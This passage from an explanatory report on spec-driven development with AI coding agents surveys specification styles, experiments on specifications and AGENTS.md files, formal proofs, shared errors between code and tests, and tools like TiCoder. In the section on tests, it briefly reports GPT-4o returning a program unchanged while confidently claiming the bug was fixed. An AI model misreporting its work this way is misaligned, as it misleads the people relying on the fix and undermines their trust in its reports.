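| Spec-anchored | People update the specification along with the code | The two can come to disagree |
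| Spec-as-source | People edit only the specification, and a model regenerates the code | The same text can produce different programs |

Spec-first takes the least upkeep, so *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) recommends it for prototypes and one-off features. The tools often don't impose one approach. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) classes Kiro as spec-first and says its specifications are deleted after release, while Agarwal and colleagues say Kiro keeps one specification per feature up to date.

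Monperrus (2026) gives a small example of spec-as-source in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*. Claude Code built a simple coding agent from a 926-word specification, and that agent then built another from the same specification. Models have probably learned a lot about coding agents, so they could fill in much of what the specification left out, but a company's payroll rules would need a longer document.

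### What a sentence pattern can fix

Kiro writes its requirements in EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which *AfterVibe* (2026) describes as a small set of semi-formal templates. Alistair Mavin and colleagues published EARS in 2009. The template for events is "When [event], the [system] shall [response]." Others begin with "While" for a continuing state or "If" for an unwanted situation.

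Suppose the office manager writes, "Unused files should go after a warning." In EARS, this could become two requirements:

- When a file has gone unused for a year, the clean-up program shall email a warning to the file's owner.
- When 30 days have passed since the warning, the clean-up program shall delete the file.

| Question | After the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Who removes the files, the program or the staff? | The program |
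| Does "go" mean delete or move elsewhere? | Delete |
| Does "should" make the removal optional? | No, "shall" makes it compulsory |
| How long after the warning? | 30 days |
| What counts as use? | Still open |
| What if the owner opens the file during the 30 days? | The program deletes it anyway |
| Can anyone get a deleted file back? | Still open |

The pattern helps by leaving slots that somebody has to fill, but the manager still had to supply the 30 days. Any slot can also hold a vague word such as "unused". The 30-day rule is now clear, yet it would delete a file that its owner had rescued the day before. An "If" requirement could prevent this, but only if someone thinks of the case. None of the templates requires anyone to check the domain assumption that an unused file is an unneeded one.

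The choice between "shall" and "should" may matter to an agent too. One practitioner told Claudino and colleagues that their team writes "must" because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

### Experiments with a specification stage

The largest controlled comparison is *SpecFirst*, by Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026). Agents had to recreate 200 command-line programs, including the database SQLite, from the documentation and an executable whose code they could not read. In one condition, an agent started work immediately. In the other, one agent experimented with the program and wrote a specification of its behavior, which a second agent used to write the code. The table shows the average share of hidden tests passed.

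| Model | Straight to code | Specification first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% |

On the hardest programs, GPT-5.5 improved from 30.8% to 40.0% with a specification. The specification seems to help partly by serving as a memory. While recreating one program without a specification, GPT-5.5 saw a full list of the program's functions early on but never returned to six groups of them, and failed 126 tests as a result. But the specification stage also made the agents investigate more, so the writing may not account for all of the improvement. GPT-5.5 did worse with a specification on 38 of the 200 programs.

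These agents could run the original program whenever they were unsure about something. Someone who commissions new software has no finished version to check, so the experiment can't show how well a specification captures what a person wants.

InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) describes a small study that tried to separate the effect of writing a specification from the effect of thinking ahead. On ten kinds of short programming task, two strong models succeeded 59% of the time when they wrote code directly and 92% when they wrote a specification first. They succeeded 95% of the time when they first reasoned about unusual cases without writing a specification.

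The same study used a banking service with 20 invariants as a harder task. A weak model scored 23.8% when it wrote the code directly, and it scored the same when one prompt asked for a specification followed by code. It scored 45% when it wrote the specification first and implemented it in a fresh step. That comparison had only four runs per condition (p ≈ 0.18), and the fresh step also gave the model a second pass at the problem. A strong model, which already did well, gained about two points.

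A specification could be helping in two ways, by making the model plan and by supplying facts that the prompt lacked, such as the behaviour of the original program in *SpecFirst* or the rules that Claude Opus 4.8 needed in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment. A specification that the model drafts from a short prompt can make it plan, but contains nothing new about what the person wants until the person corrects it. Better models will probably need less help with planning, but they will still need the missing facts.

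*CodeSpec* (2026) tests an agent that uses specifications a computer can run as checks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 200 feature-building tasks, the agent scored 49.9% on the tests, compared with 46.1% for the best of four other agents. This result agrees with that of *SpecFirst* but is harder to interpret, because the agents differed in more than their use of specifications.

Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications of 114 public projects to see whether good specifications help in practice. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of the recorded changes in the top-scoring third of projects and 20.4% in the bottom third. However, the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, so bigger and better-organised teams could explain both the better specifications and the smaller share of fixes. Results for bug density were mixed.

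### Böckeler's trial

Böckeler tried three tools in September 2025. She asked Kiro to fix a small bug, and it produced 4 user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. She used Spec Kit to attempt a medium-sized feature, a window summarising data from an existing dashboard. The tool created so many repetitive documents that she never finished. She thought she could have built the feature with ordinary AI assistance in the time she spent running it and reading its output.

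The agent didn't always use the documents properly either. Spec Kit's research notes described classes (units of code) that already existed, but the agent treated the descriptions as new requirements and wrote the classes again. With the third tool, Tessl, which was exploring spec-as-source, she generated code several times from one specification and got different results. Making the text more specific improved repeatability, which is close to Dijkstra's guess that people who had only ordinary language would have to work their way towards a well-defined formal system.

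This was one experienced developer's impression of early versions, and the tools have changed since, but the Reddit discussions that Agarwal and colleagues collected contain similar complaints. One team reported that spec-driven work used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text users pay for) as direct prompting and took about twice as long, and the team couldn't prove that the code had improved.

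### Do standing instructions help?

Many projects keep a permanent instruction file for agents, often called AGENTS.md, with an overview of the code and rules for changing it. These files cover the whole project rather than one feature, but studies of them show how agents perform when they get extra written detail with every task. Breaux and Singhal cite two studies that seem to conflict. In one, the files saved time, and in the other, unnecessary requirements made agents less successful.

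The favourable study is *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, in which Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex repeat 124 small code changes with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. The file cut the median running time by 29% and the median output by 17%. The researchers checked 50 results to make sure they were serious attempts, but did not measure whether the code was correct.

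The other study, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), supports a weaker conclusion in its current version than the one Breaux and Singhal cite. The researchers tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less familiar ones. Instruction files written by a model lowered success by 0.5 to 2 points, and those written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 points. Neither effect was statistically significant. Both kinds of file raised costs, the model-written ones by roughly a fifth, because agents followed the instructions and so ran more tests and read more code. Project overviews did not help agents find the right files sooner.

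The files had little chance to help on the 138 tasks. A model had rewritten each task description to make it precise, so the files had less missing information to supply.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran newer models on up to 17 tasks, three times in each condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 53% of the time without a context file and 56% with one, while GPT-5.5 succeeded 59% of the time without one and 57% with one. With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. The attempts that came closest to passing failed for lack of programming skill. In one, the software had to renew a login before it expired, but the agent's code retried only after the login had failed.

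The earlier studies disagree about cost, not about success, which Lulla and colleagues did not measure. Khatri suggests that they disagree because the same task can be easy for one agent and hard for another, but that doesn't explain much about cost. The content of the files may explain some of the difference. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Claude then ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner, although this result comes from only five tasks. A general overview doesn't save time in this way, because the agent can read the code itself. Gloaguen and colleagues accordingly recommend including only instructions that the project's existing documentation lacks.

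### What the extra detail costs

Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only partly or had other agents review them. In the public projects, bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines of a specification. Skipping review is risky because early drafts often contain serious faults. In four projects covered by *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), first reviews reported a blocking problem in 15 of 20 artefacts.

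In the InfoQ study, five reviewers took 48 minutes on average to check code against a specification and its design documents, and 27 minutes to check code without them. They found about half of the faults either way. With the documents, they could link 81% of their findings to a particular requirement, which may be worth the extra time for a bank that has to justify its decisions to a regulator.

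A specification also has to be kept current after it is written. Suppose it limits login sessions to 30 minutes and a later code change raises the limit to 60. If nobody edits the specification, the next agent may read it and restore the old limit. An automatic check can detect the mismatch, but a person has to decide which number is right. Details of the code go out of date fastest. Among the specifications with implementation detail, 75% name things such as classes, functions or library versions, which developers may change without altering what the software does for users.

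Unnecessary constraints also do harm because agents tend to follow them. Böckeler saw an agent apply a rule in the constitution far too eagerly. In Akli and colleagues' experiment, even a true statement about road lengths seems to have led a model to use the wrong method.

A long specification also commits people to decisions early, when they know least about the problem. The plan, the task list and the code may all depend on a choice that looked harmless in the first document. One person interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues said that a small change "might be related to 10 other features".

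### If agents write the specification too

Supporters can reply that these drawbacks date from when people wrote the documents by hand. An agent can draft or revise a specification in minutes. *AfterVibe* also recovers specifications from finished coding sessions, so a team could experiment first and record its decisions later. This answers much of Swartout and Balzer's objection, because a team that discovers a mistake while building can correct the specification and have the agent rebuild, as long as nothing irreversible has happened.

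A draft can also help people work out what they think. One interviewee reads the agent's draft while asking "is that what I want?" Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of a specification's benefit may come from helping users work out what they think, rather than from the agent having the document. They propose comparing agents that receive a specification with agents whose users wrote one but did not share it. Onagh and Nayebi's template experiment did not answer this question either.

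Agents can draft specifications quickly, but that leaves people with more pages to read, and they can't check them any faster than before. If nobody looks closely at what the agent wrote, the team may also lose the benefit of thinking the problem through. And if one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three.

### When to write more, and when less

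The evidence favours more detail when many rules have to hold at once. GPT-5.5 gained most on the hardest programs in *SpecFirst*, and the weak model in the InfoQ study seemed to gain on the banking service. More detail also makes sense when the agent cannot discover a rule, such as a company's meaning of "cloud-native", or when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. The useful additions are mostly rules about results, including invariants and negative requirements, and unusual local facts like the slow tests. Instructions on how to write the code are worth including only if the team cares about the method or the agent has already got it wrong.

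A short prompt is usually enough for a small bug, a throwaway script or a task that the model reliably gets right. Most practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that they skip specifications for small changes, and an estimated 82% of the specifications in public projects describe new features. However, the possible damage is a better guide to whether a change needs a specification than the number of lines, because changing how long a login lasts may take one line of code and still break a security rule.

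A long specification is premature when people don't yet know what they want, even if the project is large. They can ask for a rough version, try it on copies of their files, and write down the rules they discover before the agent builds the version that will run on the originals.

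## How can people check that the result is what they meant?

Trying a program on copies of real files lets people check whether it does what they meant before it can do any damage. This is a form of validation, whereas tests and proofs are mostly used for verification, which compares the program with its specification. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected many AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

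Someone could test the office clean-up program on 10,000 files, or prove that it follows its rule for every possible file, and it would still delete the price list if the server's last-opened dates were wrong. In the formula K, S ⊢ R, checking the code against S does not test whether K is true or whether R is what the manager wants.

### What a proof covers

A proof can show that a program has a certain property for every input of some kind, which testing can rarely do because each test shows only that the program behaves correctly on one input. Such proofs used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

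According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points to those libraries. They guarantee that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check built into the code). The guarantee holds in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

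A library can have this property and still do its job wrongly. For example, it could read 3 April as 4 March without crashing. The property came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project converted these tests into formal specifications automatically. This made it practical to cover 123 libraries, because nobody had to write down what each one was for, but the proofs don't show whether a library does what it was meant to do.

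Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib conforms to a published standard. That is a much stronger result, but it depended on someone having written the standard, and the office manager has no such document defining "unused files".

Software can also break unwritten rules about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

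Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs suit AI models well because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. But people still have to decide whether the proved property is the one they cared about. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for the verification company Runtime Verification in *The proof is in the spec*, also think the main difficulty has moved to choosing the specification and the assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to say which of its properties they have proved.

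*log who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten agents built and proved. The bugs people later found in it were outside what the proofs covered.

### When the code and the tests share a mistake

Most people who give work to a coding agent get tests rather than a proof, and the same model often writes both the code and the tests. Suppose the model takes "used" to mean "changed". Its program deletes the price list, and one of its tests checks that a file opened yesterday but unchanged for two years has been deleted. The test passes because it is based on the same misreading as the code.

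Tests give more protection when their mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the code. Suppose the model misreads one request in ten when it writes code. If the test writer also misreads one in ten, but independently, both misread the same request only once in a hundred. If the test writer always interprets requests the way the model did, both misread the same one in ten, and the tests catch none of the misreadings.

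Even people who never speak to each other make some of the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more inputs.

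Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 125. Some of the programmers had made the same error because parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, some compared the cosines of two angles as if that were the same as comparing the angles.

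Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much code and tests written by the same model share errors, using five models including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected faulty programs that the models had written for short Python tasks, then had each model write tests either in the conversation that contained its faulty code or in a new conversation that contained only the task description. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when written in the original conversation and 25% when written in the new one.

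The models seem to have taken the expected answers from the code. Once a model could see the program, adding the task description raised the share of faults it caught by only about two percentage points. Asking the model to reason step by step or to double-check its tests didn't close the gap, and neither did writing more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when told to double-check and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set caught more faults.

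Both percentages are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to find. They left out programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, and for each task they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest. Most of the models were also small or cheap, so the figures may not apply to the best models of late 2026. But a new conversation only hides the code and doesn't change how the model reads the request, so the tests may have missed some faults because the code and the tests were based on the same misreading.

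*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) examined real bugs and also found an advantage in working from the requirement. Five models derived expected results from requirements, and these results agreed more often with the intended behaviour than with what the program did. Their accuracy was almost unrelated to how ambiguous the requirement was, which fits the earlier finding that counting ambiguities predicts problems poorly.

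Tests people wrote earlier avoid this kind of shared error but may not cover the new work. In one case in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), GPT-4o returned a program unchanged with a confident claim that the bug was fixed. That program would pass an old test suite that doesn't exercise the bug.

A second model can review the code, but it also makes mistakes. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes rejected correct code when asked whether it matched its description.

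An easy precaution is to have a model write the tests from the request before any code exists. The tests are more useful if the person who made the request supplies a few of the expected results, because the other results depend on a model's interpretation of the request.

### Showing people something they can judge

Many people can't state the expected results in advance. In 2000 Barry Boehm described users who, when asked what they want from a screen, reply "I'll know it when I see it". The usual remedy is to build a prototype, a rough version that people can try and criticise.

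Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt compared prototyping with writing a specification first in *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (1984). Seven teams built the same small program, four from a specification and three by prototyping. The prototyping teams' programs performed about as well, with 40% less code and 45% less effort, and were easier to use and learn. However, they scored somewhat lower on functionality and robustness, and their designs were less coherent. With only seven teams, these results are rough indications at best.

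Coding agents have made prototypes easy to build, but the weakness in robustness may well remain, because someone trying out a prototype mostly sees ordinary cases. The clean-up program could work perfectly for the manager for a week before it has to process an important file.

Concrete examples can reveal unusual cases. Before deleting anything, the program could list the files it would delete, and a manager who would never have thought to define "used" might see the price list there and object. But the manager might skim a list of 212 files and miss it, so it would be better to show a few files that would be deleted under one reading of "used" and kept under another.

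### Approving tests instead of writing them

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two American universities that chooses such examples automatically. A model writes many candidate programs and many tests from one request, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly, and discards the programs that conflict with the user's answer.

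For example, of the ten invented clean-up programs, six go by the date last opened, three by the date last changed, and one by both.

| File | Programs that keep it | Programs that delete it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-entry log (changed yesterday, not opened for 2 years) | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Price list (opened yesterday, not changed for 2 years) | 7 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Old brochure (neither for 3 years) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
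| Draft letter (both last week) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

TiCoder would ask about the log first. If the manager wants to keep it, TiCoder rules out the six programs that would delete it. The remaining four treat the price list differently, so TiCoder would ask about that next. If the manager wants to keep it too, only the program that checks both dates is left. By answering two easy questions, the manager has identified a rule that only one of the ten programs followed. Like other methods that rely on disagreement, this one can't help if all ten programs are based on the same misreading.

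In the user study, 15 programmers each did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. They had to find the correct program among GPT-3.5's suggestions, or say there was none. One assistant listed five programs. The other two first asked about two tests and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers.

| | List only | Approve or reject tests | Supply the expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
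| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (out of 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Approving or rejecting tests improved people's judgements (p = 0.001). The improvement from supplying outputs was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in time. People reported less mental load with both kinds of question.

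It may be easier to recognise a correct answer than to produce one. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 was 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved 3 if the model had proposed it. On another task, though, both proposed answers were wrong and everyone rejected them.

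If a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder throws away every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues want users to be able to skip questions.

They also tested TiCoder on two collections of Python tasks with a simulated user who always knew the right answer. They report an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five questions, but the gains in their detailed results for seven models average 33.5 points. The larger figure may come from an earlier set of weaker models. GPT-3.5 and the two versions of GPT-4 gained between 16 and 22 points. Most of the benefit came early. On one collection, a single approval or rejection raised a GPT-4 model's score from 67% to 82%, and four more added only two points.

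### From examples to general rules

A few approved tests leave most of a program's behaviour unspecified. TiCoder's forerunner, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), described plans to move from single tests to richer formal specifications, which state a rule for every case.

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2024), Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues had models turn descriptions of functions into checks on what must be true after the function has run. The checks caught 64 real bugs from a collection of faults in Java projects. With GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, a team reviews and approves a statement of what the software should do, then an agent writes the code and a proof that it conforms to the statement. GitHub Next has not yet measured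 whether this saves reviewers time.

People find a formal rule harder to judge than an example. A manager can say whether the price list should stay but may not notice a mistake in a line of logic. *Testing Specifications In Dafny* (2024) proposes testing specifications, because nobody can prove them correct. One method makes small changes to a specification to find where it is too weak, and another checks it against particular cases. For the clean-up program, someone could check whether the formal rule allows the program to delete a file that a colleague opened yesterday, and tell the manager the answer in plain words.

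### When the requirement changes and the tests don't

Examples and tests go out of date when people change their minds. In *Spec-Driven Development*, an October 2026 podcast episode, the developer Markus Eisele describes a case where the design for an online shop's cart policy changed from 30 to 90 days, but the code stayed at 30. The old tests still passed, and every requirement's ID was still linked to its tests.

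Links between requirements and tests help people find the tests for a requirement. A link records only that the two belong together, so it stays in place when someone changes a number in the requirement and leaves the old number in the test. A report that every requirement has a passing test can therefore be accurate even when the software follows an old version of a requirement.

An example between the two values would expose the problem. If the policy sets how long the shop keeps an abandoned cart, a 60-day-old cart should be gone under the old rule and still there under the new one. When a requirement changes, someone can find a case like this, work out the expected result from the new requirement, and run it as a test before the agent changes the code. The test should fail. If it passes, either the code already follows the new rule or the test doesn't check what changed.

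### Reports, plans and other work that can't be run

People can't run a report or a plan as they can a program, so they have to judge the document itself. Some of the same checks apply to documents, but there is little evidence for using them this way. The TiCoder study used short Python functions, and none of the other experiments in this section tested documents.

People can check a plan by asking what it would do with specific examples. Suppose the office manager asks for a plan to move old files to cheaper storage. Before approving it, the manager could pick the price list, the insurance policy and the brochure, and ask what would happen to each. If the plan doesn't cover one of them, it has a gap. If it would put the insurance policy somewhere that takes two days to reach, the manager can decide whether that matters. Before reading a report, people can write down a few questions it must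 answer, so that they judge it by those questions rather than by how fluent it is.

Before it starts, the model can restate the request as it interprets it. This works only if the restatement adds detail that the request lacked. If a manager asks for a plan to move unused files, "You want a plan for moving unused files" repeats the ambiguity. The manager could correct a more specific restatement, such as "I'll include files that people read but never edit." Like a list of assumptions, a restatement will omit any choice that the model didn't identify as one.

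**A partial draft**, made up of an outline and one finished section, shows the level of detail, the intended reader and the kind of evidence to expect in the full version, while changes still take little work. This is the closest thing to a prototype. But people see only the part they ask for, so it makes sense to choose the section where a misunderstanding would do the most damage, such as the plan's instructions for deleting the originals.
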